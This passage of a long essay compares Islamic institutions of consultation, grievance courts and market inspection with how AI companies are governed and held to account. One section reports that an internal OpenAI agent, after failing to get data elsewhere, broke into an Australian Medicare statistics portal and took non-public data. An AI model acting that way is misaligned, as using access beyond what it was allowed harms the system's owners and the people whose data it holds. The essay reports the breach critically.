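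Under the test of effective control, both courts may be partly right. Anthropic controls what Claude learns before delivery, and apparently very little of what the military does with it afterwards. The company's duty would then cover how it trains Claude and whether it is honest about Claude's faults, while the Pentagon would answer for the targets it chooses and the people it watches. Neither side would get quite what it wanted. The government's best argument for calling Anthropic a risk is that the company shapes how Claude behaves, which is also a good argument for holding the company responsible for that behaviour.

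The government's complaint about trust is weaker. Criticising a powerful customer in the newspapers doesn't make a supplier untrustworthy by Ibn Taymiyya's standard, which is to fear God and not people. But it is only weak evidence that the supplier is trustworthy, since the publicity may be good for business.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. The September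 ruling stands while the request is pending.

When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court's comparison left out the Americans whom the Pentagon might use Claude to watch. They are not parties to the case, although the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon needed their agreement to the terms it wanted.

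## Consultation, and whether its result binds

People who hold power for others should presumably consult them before using it. Jurists base this practice, called *shura* (consultation), on two verses of the Qur'an. They disagree about whether a ruler must do what the people he consulted want. Modern writers call consultation *mu'lima* if it only informs him and *mulzima* if its result binds him.

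### Two verses, and one of them has no leader

In Qur'an 3:159, God tells the Prophet to pardon his followers, ask forgiveness for them and consult them, and then, "when you have decided", to trust in God. The Arabic "you" is singular, so the Prophet alone seems to make the decision after hearing their views.

The other verse, 42:38, describes good believers as those who answer their Lord, keep up their prayers, conduct their affairs by consultation among themselves, and give from what they have. It mentions no leader who might overrule them. But the chapter dates from Mecca, before Muslims had a state, so the verse may describe a good habit rather than a constitution. Those who think consultation is compulsory point out that the verse places it between prayer and giving, both duties.

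Muhammad Asad, an Austrian-born convert who worked on proposals for Pakistan's constitution, thought Qur'an 42:38 settled whether the result of consultation binds. In *The Principles of State and Government in Islam* (1961), he argued that "their affairs" covers all public business and that "among themselves" means the whole community. He concluded, from only three words of Arabic, that an elected assembly must make the laws and that its votes bind the head of state.

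### The decision before Uhud

In 625, an army from Mecca marched on Medina. The Prophet wanted to fight from behind the town's defences, and several companions agreed with him. Most of the others wanted to go out and meet the enemy, especially younger men who had missed the victory at Badr the year before. He gave way and put on his armour. The men then worried that they had pushed him into it and offered to leave the choice to him. He answered that a prophet who has put on his armour doesn't take it off until he has fought. The Muslims lost the battle at Uhud, and about seventy of them died.

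Asad saw this as a leader obeying a majority he thought was wrong. He dated 3:159 to just before the battle, so that the Prophet's conduct would show what the verse means. Most commentators date it after the battle, which fits the wording better, since God is telling the Prophet to pardon people who had failed him. The later date still supports the case for consultation, because God would then be telling him to keep consulting men whose advice had just led to a defeat.

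Defenders of the advisory view reply that the Prophet followed the majority because he chose to. When the men wavered, he held to the plan, which looks like the moment of decision in 3:159. But the men had only offered to let him decide and hadn't voted to stay in Medina, and an army can't reopen its plans every time somebody has doubts. The story shows that a leader may defer to a majority against his own judgment, but it doesn't show that he must.

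### The case for a free decision

Al-Qurtubi, whose commentary told the story of the Kaaba's key, considered consultation advisory. He expected the people consulted to disagree, and said the ruler should find the opinion closest to the Qur'an and the Prophet's example and act on it. He also reported that al-Shafi'i, the founder of the Shafi'i school, compared God's command that the Prophet consult others to asking a virgin's opinion about her marriage, which is meant to please her and isn't obligatory.

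Yet al-Qurtubi also passed on one of the strongest statements in favour of consultation, from the Andalusian judge Ibn Atiyya (d. 1146). Ibn Atiyya wrote that a ruler who does not consult people of learning and religion must be removed, and that nobody disputes this. It is doubtful that nobody did, since according to Abou El Fadl's *Islam and the Challenge of Democracy* (2003), most Sunni jurists thought only a clear and major sin justified removing a ruler. Ibn Atiyya's rule also does not cover a ruler who consults and then ignores the advice.

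The Syrian scholar al-Buti (d. 2013) concluded from the truce of Hudaybiyya that the law provides for consultation but does not make it binding. The Prophet made that truce with the Meccans in 628, although many companions hated its terms and Umar argued with him about them. However, the Prophet told Umar that he was God's messenger and would not disobey Him, which suggests that he was following a revelation, and no later ruler can claim to be doing that.

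Near the end of his treatise, Ibn Taymiyya wrote that no ruler can do without consultation. If an adviser shows him what the Qur'an, the Prophet's example or the consensus of Muslims requires, he must follow it, however important the people who disagree. If Muslims dispute the question, he should ask each adviser for an opinion and reasons, then act on the opinion closest to the Qur'an and the Prophet's example. The ruler must therefore follow the strongest evidence even if most of his advisers disagree, but he judges which evidence is strongest.

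### The case for a binding result

Asad answered the argument from the singular "you" with two sayings of the Prophet. In the first, the Prophet explains that "deciding" means consulting knowledgeable people and then following them. This saying would settle the argument if it were certainly authentic, but Asad took it from Ibn Kathir's commentary rather than from one of the main hadith collections. In the second, the Prophet tells Abu Bakr and Umar that he will not go against them when they agree. This supports binding a ruler to the advice of two close advisers, rather than to that of an elected parliament.

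The practice of the first four caliphs was a bigger problem for Asad. He admitted that they sometimes followed the majority of their advisers, sometimes the minority, and sometimes neither. He explained that the empire was growing too fast for advisers to stay informed, and that tribal interests might have influenced their advice. The head of an AI company could say much the same about her own advisers, since the technology changes every month and many advisers have something to gain. Asad's better argument was that few rulers have Umar's judgment, so a constitution shouldn't depend on it.

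Ahmad al-Raysuni, a Moroccan jurist who wrote a book on shura, also defends majority decisions. Opponents quote Qur'an 6:116, which warns that most people on earth would lead the Prophet astray. Al-Raysuni answers that such verses are about unbelief, not about Muslims settling their common affairs.

The idea of office as a trust gives some support to both sides, although this is an inference. Ibn Taymiyya called rulers both guardians and agents. A guardian who has lost an orphan's money can't defend himself by saying that others outvoted him, and if a ruler answers for his decisions in the same way, he should be free to make them. But a merchant's agent can't overrule the merchant, so if a ruler is the people's agent, he should be bound by what they decide.

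The advisory reading of 3:159 seems more natural, and 42:38 is too short to decide the question. The argument for binding consultation is mainly about what happens when rulers are free to ignore advice, and it is much stronger on that point than as a reading of the verses. In Asad's view, the community holds its own power only in trust from God, so even a binding majority vote can't authorise what God's law forbids.

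### Who is asked, and how many must agree

The verses don't specify whom a ruler should consult. Ibn Khuwayz Mandad, an early Maliki jurist whom al-Qurtubi quotes, said rulers should consult scholars about religion, army leaders about war, leading citizens about the public's interests, and ministers and governors about running the country.

Choosing a ruler raised the same difficulty. According to Abou El Fadl, the theologian al-Asamm (d. 816) wanted each person's consent. Most jurists left the choice to the *ahl al-hall wa-l-aqd*, "those who loosen and bind", who had enough power to secure the public's obedience or consent. Many of these jurists distrusted ordinary people, and one described them as floating "with every ebb and flow".

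Asad rejected a council that the ruler picks. He argued that forming a council is itself a public affair, so 42:38 requires consultation about that too. In a large society, he held, this means elections in which men and women vote. The assembly would pass laws and settle major policy, and the head of state would preside over it and run the daily administration. Ordinary laws would need a simple majority, but Asad suggested two thirds for exceptional decisions, such as going to war or deposing the government.

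Asad would also apply the rule against asking for office to elections, and disqualify anyone who campaigned for a seat. He saw that a rich candidate could get friends or a party to campaign for him, but thought this would be much harder.

### Twelve advisers and one model

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company asks twelve people whether to release a model that is very good at breaking into computers. Seven say yes and five say no. None of the jurists cited here discusses such a case, so what follows is an inference.

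On the advisory view, she may do either, provided she has really asked. Under Ibn Taymiyya's method, she would have to ask for reasons as well as votes. If one of the five shows that the release would break a law she is bound to obey, she may not go ahead with it, even if the other eleven disagree.

On the binding view, a simple majority obliges her to release the model even if she thinks it is dangerous. If release is more like going to war, Asad's two-thirds rule requires eight votes, so the model is not released.

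Uhud is an awkward precedent because the leader was more cautious than the majority and, as Asad says, events proved him right. It might be better for the council's vote to bind her only when it opposes a release. She could then hold back a model even if the council wanted it released. She can never recall weights once she publishes them, but she can release a delayed model the next month. Delay can also do harm, for instance if hospitals need the model to find their own security flaws, but the council could press her again in a few weeks.

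The choice of advisers probably matters more than the voting rule. Following Ibn Khuwayz Mandad, she would ask security specialists about attacks, and people who run hospitals and banks about how an attack would affect them. If all twelve advisers work for her and own shares, she learns very little from a unanimous vote.

Some companies do limit their chief executive in this way. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on that company's safety policy, lists the chief executive, another senior officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as veto points on big capabilities. A veto is stronger than advice, but the commentary counts these among the policy's "soft" commitments and notes that the company can change the policy at any time, so the vetoes bind only until the company changes them.

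### What AI companies have asked the public

The main public exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI have been about how models should behave, not whether to release them. In 2023, Anthropic and a partner organisation asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), participants could vote on existing rules or add their own, so they partly set the agenda. The resulting rules shared about half their values with those Anthropic had written itself and used to train Claude. The vote was advisory, and the company later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to Claude's rules.

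OpenAI publishes its rules for models in a document called the Model Spec. By August 2025, it had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. That month, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* reported another exercise, in which about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the Spec. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

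OpenAI's staff and models turned the disagreements into proposals, and an internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody took the final proposals back to the participants, so this too was advisory consultation. OpenAI was less willing to change a rule the higher it stood in the Spec's hierarchy, which gave the public the least influence over the firmest rules. The company reasonably explained that participants had judged single answers without considering, for example, whether a permissive rule would help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. But it could have explained that risk to them and asked again.

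The companies consulted the public less visibly on their main rulebooks of 2026. In January, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a long document that it uses in training and that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank unnamed colleagues and external reviewers, and list several Claude models among the authors. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it sought feedback from external experts and earlier versions of Claude, but mentions no public vote or survey.

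Anthropic's consultation with experts is close to the older practice of consulting people of learning, and it is entirely advisory. The experts may have had a good deal of influence, but outsiders can't tell, because they don't know who the experts were or what advice Anthropic turned down. Asking earlier versions of Claude may be a good way to find unclear passages, but it is a poor check on Anthropic because Anthropic trained those models.

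Anthropic has since asked more people about broader questions. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports dialogues with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic (2026) also published a survey of 51,993 Americans that it conducted in November and December 2025. The survey reached far more people than the 2023 exercise, but it was an opinion poll about hopes, fears and regulation. Respondents saw no draft rule, so it hardly counts as shura.

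OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organising it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text, but that public feedback has led to many changes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a summary of the October announcement, mentions no public consultation before the revision. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that, after publishing the revision, the company asked people where they disagreed with the balance it had struck.

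That reverses the order of 3:159, where consultation comes before the decision. The order may matter less for a document that OpenAI revises often, since comments on one version can inform the next. But a finished text is usually harder to change than a draft.

The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* criticises Anthropic's constitution on similar grounds. Under the constitution, Anthropic decides, and the article argues that such a thorough document makes questions look settled that the public should still be debating. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that the constitution doesn't say who must approve changes to it, but also argues that a document this new shouldn't be hard to amend. Both points are fair, but they can conflict, because Anthropic would be slower to correct its mistakes if it had to win a public vote for every change.

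### When the council protects itself

Binding consultation, unlike advice, risks letting a small group impose a ruler chosen from its own members. When Umar was dying in 644, he named six men to choose one of themselves as the next caliph, and their decision bound everyone. If they split evenly, the side with Abd al-Rahman ibn Awf would prevail. All six were from the Prophet's tribe, Quraysh. The Muslims of Medina who had taken the Prophet in and fought for him had no member among the six.

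A company could do this by accident. Suppose it gives nine respected experts a binding vote on releases and lets them choose their own successors. They will probably choose people like themselves, and in ten years the company may have a council that nobody outside it can change. If the council were only advisory, the chief executive could at least overrule members who had become complacent. Anthropic's trustees already choose their successors in roughly this way, and the founders' votes decide most other matters.

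Asad would reply that the fault lies in how the circle was chosen. Electing the council removes much of the problem in a state, because a state has a list of citizens. An AI company has customers in many countries and affects people who have never used its models, so it isn't clear who should vote. Limiting the vote to customers would exclude the disability claimant whose county uses the model, and limiting it to Americans would exclude a hospital in Kenya.

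A company could instead let outside bodies, such as a patients' association, a trade union and a foreign regulator, appoint the members, each for a single term. The comparison is an inference, but this arrangement would partly resemble Ibn Khuwayz Mandad's list, since each member would be there for a particular kind of knowledge. The circle would still be small, and somebody would have to choose the bodies. But the chief executive couldn't replace the members, and they couldn't choose their own successors.

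The public might prefer such a council to the present arrangement. In Anthropic's survey, 43% of Americans trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 15% trusted AI companies. The federal government was trusted by 20%, so people might not trust a council of ministers much more than the company.

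## Grievance courts for complaints against the powerful

Consultation came before a decision, so it did little for a farmer whose land a governor had already taken. She could sue him before an ordinary judge, or *qadi*, but the qadi usually had no soldiers to enforce a ruling against a governor who had his own. For cases like hers, Muslim rulers held *mazalim* ("injustices") sessions, where the ruler or his delegate heard complaints against officials and other powerful people.

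### What a qadi could not do

A qadi waited for someone to sue, then asked the plaintiff for evidence, normally from witnesses of good character. He couldn't delay once either side asked for a ruling, and he couldn't send them to mediation unless both agreed. *Justice and Islamic Law* (2026) describes how the Persian scholar Davani urged local rulers to hold mazalim (grievance) sessions because litigants were exploiting procedure to deadlock the ordinary courts, which also couldn't deal with violent crime.

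Davani built on al-Mawardi, whose *Ordinances of Government* has a long chapter on grievance courts. *Ẓulm by Maẓālim?* (Fuess 2009) finds that later treatises added nothing of substance to that chapter.

The chapter in *A Translation of al-Māwardī’s Chapter on the Maẓālim Tribunal* (2025) lists ten kinds of case. The presiding official could open three without waiting for a complaint: oppression by governors, unjust taxes, and wrongdoing by the clerks who kept the state's accounts. He could also inspect public endowments on his own initiative, and return land that officials had seized if he found the seizure in the files. But if a powerful private person had taken the land, the owner had to bring a complaint. The other kinds were unpaid salaries, judgments that a qadi was too weak to enforce, public wrongs that the market inspector couldn't stop, neglect of public worship, and ordinary lawsuits.

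Al-Mawardi doesn't explain why some cases needed no complainant. A plausible reason is that people living under a brutal governor are the least likely to complain about him.

Five groups had to attend each session. Guards controlled the strong and the unruly, judges explained procedure and established rights, and jurists advised on hard points. Secretaries wrote down what happened, and witnesses certified the rulings.

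The official could call witnesses himself, make them swear oaths, and hear people whose character a qadi would have doubted. He could hold a defendant for three days or longer. In a land dispute, he could freeze the property and have a trustworthy outsider manage it until the witnesses arrived. Unlike a qadi, he could also frighten people into telling the truth.

If a timid man accused a powerful one of taking his house and neither had evidence, al-Mawardi told the official to suspect the powerful man, since someone so weak would hardly dare to sue him without a reason. The official should then press the defendant on how he came to own the house, but he couldn't decide the case on this suspicion. The court also couldn't allow what Islamic law forbade. Some officials ruled against a defendant because a document was in his handwriting, even when he denied that its contents were true. Al-Mawardi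 reported that the careful scholars rejected this and would use the document only to put pressure on the defendant.

The power to intimidate is dangerous even with these limits. When a claim looked weak, the official could intimidate the plaintiff, which must have deterred some honest people from bringing complaints.

### A widow and a caliph's son

The caliph al-Ma'mun (r. 813–833) heard complaints on Sundays. As he got up from one session, a woman in rags told him, in verse, that she was a widow and that a lion had taken her land. He answered, also in verse, that she should return with her opponent on the appointed day.

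The widow returned on a Sunday before anyone else. When al-Ma'mun asked where her opponent was, she said he was the man standing next to the caliph, al-Ma'mun's son al-Abbas. Al-Ma'mun told his judge (or, in another version, his vizier) to seat the two together and hear the case in front of him. The widow began to raise her voice, and a chamberlain rebuked her. Al-Ma'mun told him to leave her alone, saying that truth had made her speak and falsehood had silenced his son. Then he ordered the return of her land.

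Al-Mawardi approved of the caliph al-Ma'mun having someone else judge the widow's case against his son, because a father may rule against his son but not in his favor. His other reason was that the widow was too lowly for a caliph to address, though al-Ma'mun had already spoken to her. The story is suspiciously neat, and the only evidence in it is her loud voice and the son's silence.

Al-Mawardi also describes a man from Yemen who told the caliph Umar ibn Abd al-Aziz (r. 717–720) that an earlier caliph, al-Walid, had seized his property. Umar sent for the register of state lands and found the seizure recorded. He had the entry struck out and gave the man his land back with double its revenue. Al-Mawardi let the court rely on the state's own records against the state, so the man needed no witnesses, but this works only if officials write down what they take.

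### The courts under the Mamluks

The Mamluk sultans (1250–1517) began as slave soldiers and needed to look legitimate more than most rulers did. Sultan al-Nasir, the most likely royal reader of Ibn Taymiyya's treatise, built a grand hall for grievance sessions in the citadel of Cairo. He sat beside the throne instead of on it to show that he was almost the equal of his subjects. His seat was so high that his feet barely touched the ground. The chief judges of the four Sunni schools sat on his right, with the head of the treasury and the market inspector of Cairo behind them.

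A plaintiff could submit a petition in six ways, including leaving it at the citadel or handing it to a chamberlain. On session days the sultan's private secretary read him a selection of the petitions, so plaintiffs who knew someone at court had an advantage.

Fuess reports figures from the historian Jørgen Nielsen, who collected 63 cases from roughly 1250 to 1387. Of these, 21 are decrees for a single monastery in Sinai. Nearly half of the rest concern land, endowments or inheritance, and at least nine are complaints about abuse of power by officials. Fuess finds no such complaint under the weak sultans who followed al-Nasir, when powerful emirs ran the state. Few records survive, but the pattern makes sense because sultans who took orders from their emirs couldn't punish them.

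The courts did help some people. In 1418 the governor of Cairo demanded five dinars from a poor man who wanted to bury his drowned son. The man couldn't pay and had to leave the body beside the Nile, where dogs began to eat it. When Sultan al-Mu'ayyad heard of this, he had the governor whipped at the regular session.

Such justice also made sultans popular and required little of them. When a soldier claimed a well that Baybars, an early sultan, had begun and the soldier had finished, Baybars took off his sword and stood before the chief judge. The judge let Baybars keep the well but made him pay for the soldier's work. Carl Petry, another historian whom Fuess quotes, says the admired Sultan Qaytbay's rulings for widows and orphans usually involved "petty sums". The widows who recovered this money may not have cared about his motives.

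Other sultans used the sessions to commit injustices. Al-Ghawri (r. 1501–1516) wanted to execute a couple for adultery after the man had confessed in writing. A deputy judge, al-Zankaluni, asked whether the execution would still be lawful if the man withdrew his confession, and the four chief judges told the sultan that the law allowed a withdrawal. Al-Ghawri replied that the decision was his. He dismissed all four, had al-Zankaluni beaten to death, and hanged the couple at the door of another judge who had disobeyed him.

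Under al-Ghawri, influential men also set up private benches outside their houses, where their doormen took complaints and collected penalties. He banned the benches in 1513, then allowed them again that year after his emirs, who profited from them, argued that people would otherwise lose their rights.

Historians disagree about how far royal justice departed from Islamic law. Irwin (2002) quotes Nielsen's view that a ruler's discretionary power let him set the law aside as well as supplement it. Fuess thinks the sultans' decrees were not meant to contradict Islamic law. Rapoport (2012) summarises an older account of an uneasy truce, in which rulers couldn't legislate, but scholars half accepted the rules that rulers made anyway by preaching obedience. In al-Zankaluni's case, at least, the judges stated the law correctly and the sultan ignored them.

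### When the complaint is against the ruler

Villagers near Basra claimed land that the caliph al-Mahdi held. Neither he nor his sons and successors, al-Hadi and Harun al-Rashid, would give it up, although al-Rashid's own vizier, Ja'far, ran the grievance court. In the end Ja'far bought the land from al-Rashid for 20,000 dirhams and gave it to the villagers, who never got a court ruling in their favor. Al-Mawardi suspected that al-Rashid had arranged the purchase to protect his family's reputation.

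The ruler judged his own servants in these courts, and nobody could make him appear as a defendant. Baybars stood before a judge by choice, and he could dismiss that judge. People with complaints against a sultan's favourites learned to wait. The daughter of al-Mu'ayyad, for example, brought her property claim against a favourite of Sultan Jaqmaq only after Jaqmaq died.

Al-Nasir twice dismissed complaints against his favourite al-Nashw, who managed his private treasury. Pressure from soldiers and the public finally forced him to let al-Nashw be arrested and tortured to death, and Cairo celebrated for a week. Al-Nashw was held to account in a sense, but by this pressure rather than by the court.

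### Saudi Arabia's board and Pakistan's ombudsman

Saudi Arabia's Board of Grievances, which dates from the 1950s, keeps the old name, *Diwan al-Mazalim*. It is now a system of administrative courts with its own courts of appeal and supreme court. Under its 2007 law, its judges can cancel a ministry's decision, award compensation and settle disputes over government contracts. They may not hear cases about "acts of sovereignty", and the board reports directly to the king.

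Applying this to AI is an inference. A startup that lost its computing licence through a ministry's mistake could probably sue in a grievance court. Someone with a complaint against Humain, the state's AI company, might have to go to a different court because Humain is a company, not a ministry. If the king himself had decided who got the chips, the judges might call that an act of sovereignty.

A presidential order created Pakistan's federal ombudsman in 1983. His title, *Wafaqi Mohtasib*, comes from the market inspector, although his work is closer to mazalim. People can complain to him about maladministration by a federal agency, free of charge and without a lawyer, and well over 100,000 a year now do. He can also open investigations himself and compel witnesses and documents as a civil court can. But he issues recommendations, and an agency that objects to one can challenge it before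 the president. He could presumably investigate an algorithm that miscalculates electricity bills but not one that picks bombing targets, because foreign affairs and defence are outside his powers.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It was an internal system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and took both public and non-public data.

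Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email the next afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

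In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the incident. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported in November that it was still unclear whether the breach had violated any Australian law.

OpenAI isn't a governor or a tax collector, so in al-Mawardi's court its agent's break-in would most resemble a seizure by a powerful private person (the comparison is an inference), and the court would need a complainant. Patients are the most obvious candidates, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached their records. Services Australia has a clearer complaint, but its portal had a security flaw and its process for reading mail was slow, so it had reasons to prefer a quiet settlement. For nearly three months, nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known there were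 grounds for a complaint.

In such cases al-Mawardi accepted four kinds of proof: a confession, the official's own knowledge, witnesses, or so many reports that collusion was impossible. Australia has a confession, and the agency's server records can confirm some of it, but OpenAI's logs hold the evidence of what the agent was trying to do and where else it went. The company found the breach while reviewing what Information Age calls "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

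A parliamentary committee questioned the companies on 6 October. *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the committee that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. This may well be true, but it is the account of a company under question, based on its own records. Al-Ma'mun could make his own son sit down to answer a complaint, whereas OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, and *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) noted the absence of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

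The government's review of its own conduct repeated the old weakness of the mazalim courts. The prime minister's department reviewed the incident with several agencies, including Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings. The defence minister said the unpublished report shows the country has "really good cybersecurity protections". National security may justify keeping parts of the report secret, but the public can't check the minister's summary. The emails and messages became public only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

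The government accepted all 18 recommendations. It plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for refusing independent checks of their models or for failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It is also considering making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Like al-Mawardi's official investigating a governor, such a regulator wouldn't have to wait for a victim to complain, but it would still depend on companies to report incidents that only they had seen.

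### The suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices, and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

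In Australia there was a definite wrong but no obvious private plaintiff. The California suit has willing plaintiffs, but most of the harm they fear hasn't happened. This may cause them trouble early on, because California's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. The mazalim courts could act against a governor without a private plaintiff, but al-Mawardi was thinking of oppression that had already taken place.

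The executives' warnings resemble the document in the defendant's handwriting. The executives can hardly deny making them, but they can deny that the warnings prove an unfair business practice. Al-Mawardi's careful scholars wouldn't have ruled against the executives on the warnings alone. They would have used the warnings to press the executives on what they knew and what they did about it, which seems about right. An American court can do something similar by ordering the companies to hand over internal documents, if the case lasts long enough.

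### If the defendant holds all the records

None of the classical rules dealt with a defendant who holds nearly all the evidence in a form few outsiders can read. Several of the rules can still be adapted, though all of this is inference.

Al-Mawardi lets grievance courts freeze disputed land, and this is the best power to adapt first to AI companies. A court could order a company to deposit its AI agents' logs with an outside custodian, who would keep them sealed until a judge opened them. The company would have to deposit the logs as it creates them, because after a complaint it has a reason to destroy them. The logs may contain customers' private conversations, so the judge should open only what a particular case needs.

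If logs are missing, the court should presume that they would have hurt the company's case. This presumption goes further than al-Mawardi, who let judges use suspicion to guide their questioning but not to decide the verdict. Some Islamic banks set a closer precedent by shifting the burden of proof to customers who kept the books.

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day, so a 30-day search of the logs would cost at least $15 million. No patient could pay that, and a small regulator might not be able to either. The company should pay when its own system caused the incident. The court's engineers should choose what to search, in a role similar to that of al-Mawardi's jurists, who dealt with hard points of law.

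The court would also need judges whom neither the company nor the government could dismiss, since governments buy AI, own AI companies and sometimes leave security holes in their portals. The law would have to set how long companies must keep their logs, because OpenAI's reviewers would have found nothing in August if the company had deleted its logs after 30 days.

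## Public inspection of markets and conduct

The *muhtasib*, the official who inspected markets and public conduct, dealt with offences such as a baker making every loaf slightly too light. Such a baker could cheat a whole neighbourhood for months, because no customer lost enough to sue him and the grievance courts heard bigger cases.

Jurists call the inspector's work *hisba*. They also use the word for the duty of all Muslims to command right and forbid wrong, though once someone has dealt with a wrong, the others need not. Ibn Taymiyya, who wrote a separate treatise on hisba, thought every public office existed to command right and forbid wrong.

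### The inspector's rounds

Al-Shayzari's *The Book of the Islamic Market Inspector*, translated by R. P. Buckley (1999), is the oldest surviving practical manual for inspectors from the Islamic east. Al-Shayzari wrote it in the twelfth century, probably in Syria, for an inspector who had asked him for help. Its forty chapters cover trades from sausage making to eye medicine and describe the frauds found in many of them.

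The inspector's first concern was weights and measures. Units differed from town to town and coins varied in quality, which made it easy for dishonest traders to cheat. He also made sure that cooks washed their pots, and he kept a register of bakers and their shops. Some of his work concerned safety. Al-Mawardi said he should stop ship owners from overloading their ships or setting sail in strong winds. According to the Egyptian historian al-Maqrizi, the inspector's deputies warned swimming teachers not to put children at risk.

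Ibn Taymiyya described fraud as selling goods whose outside is better than their inside. His example was a grain seller whom the Prophet passed in the market. The Prophet pushed his hand into the heap, found it damp underneath, and asked why the seller hadn't put the wet grain on top where people could see it.

Al-Shayzari wanted the inspector to warn first offenders and punish repeat offenders in proportion to the offence. A whip and a tall pointed cap for offenders hung from the inspector's booth as a deterrent. Crimes with fixed penalties went to a judge. Apothecaries gave the most trouble because they had more tricks than any inspector could know, and al-Shayzari advised frightening them.

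### The inspector and the volunteer

Al-Mawardi listed nine differences between the appointed inspector and an ordinary Muslim who takes up hisba voluntarily. A shopper who sees a butcher pressing on the scales may tell him to stop or attend to something else. The inspector must intervene, answer anyone who asks for his help, and look for open wrongs that nobody has reported. Unlike the volunteer, he can hire helpers, punish offenders, and draw a salary from the treasury. He can also use his own judgement about local custom, such as how far a shop bench may stick out into the street, but not about Islamic law.

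Al-Ghazali gave volunteers much more power. In his account, which Buckley translates alongside the manual, a volunteer who comes across a wrong without prying first explains that it is wrong, since the offender may not know. Next he appeals to the offender's conscience. If that fails, he may use harsh words, such as calling the man a fool, but not obscenities or anything untrue. He may then act directly, for instance by pouring away wine, but he should avoid breaking the jar if he can. After that he may threaten the offender, then strike him, and finally gather armed helpers.

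Some jurists required the ruler's permission for this last step, because it could lead to civil strife. Al-Ghazali thought it more logical not to require permission, and expected the step to be taken rarely. Al-Mawardi's division looks much safer, because both sides in a street fight can believe they are forbidding wrong.

Al-Ghazali was more careful about independence. He tells of an old man who used to get scraps for his cat from the butcher next door. One day the man saw the butcher do something wrong. He went home and got rid of the cat before returning to rebuke the butcher, who told him he would get no more scraps for the cat.

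### Experts from each trade

An inspector could not know the tricks of every trade, so al-Shayzari let him appoint an *arif*, an honest and experienced member of the trade, to watch the others. The *arif* told the inspector how the traders cheated, what goods had come in and what those goods cost. Al-Shayzari mentions such experts for nine trades, including butchers, dyers and surgeons.

In Fatimid Cairo, the arif (expert) of the bakers owned a bread shop, and another baker was undercutting him. The arif set two of the market inspector's helpers on his competitor, and they fined him. When the chief judge visited the mosque, the baker complained to him. The judge summoned the inspector, who said the arif was entirely responsible. The judge then dismissed the arif and fined him the same amount the baker had been fined.

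This suggests that an AI inspector's engineers could misuse their position in the same way if they came from a rival company. They shouldn't decide whom to investigate, and companies need someone like the chief judge to complain to.

### How the office worked in practice

The Prophet is said to have put a woman, Samra bint Nuhayk, in charge of the market in Medina, and the caliph Umar later appointed another. These early officials seem to have dealt mainly with weights, measures and order in the market. The Abbasid caliphs introduced the title of muhtasib in the eighth century and added religion and morals to the job.

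Under the Fatimids, who ruled Egypt from 969 to 1171, the inspector became a high dignitary. When a new inspector took office in 1023, twelve camels led his procession. Buckley suspects that the post was often an honour and that assistants did the work, since one man might also be in charge of the police, the ports and the tax office. The historian S. D. Goitein found almost no mention of inspectors in the everyday papers that survive from Fatimid Cairo.

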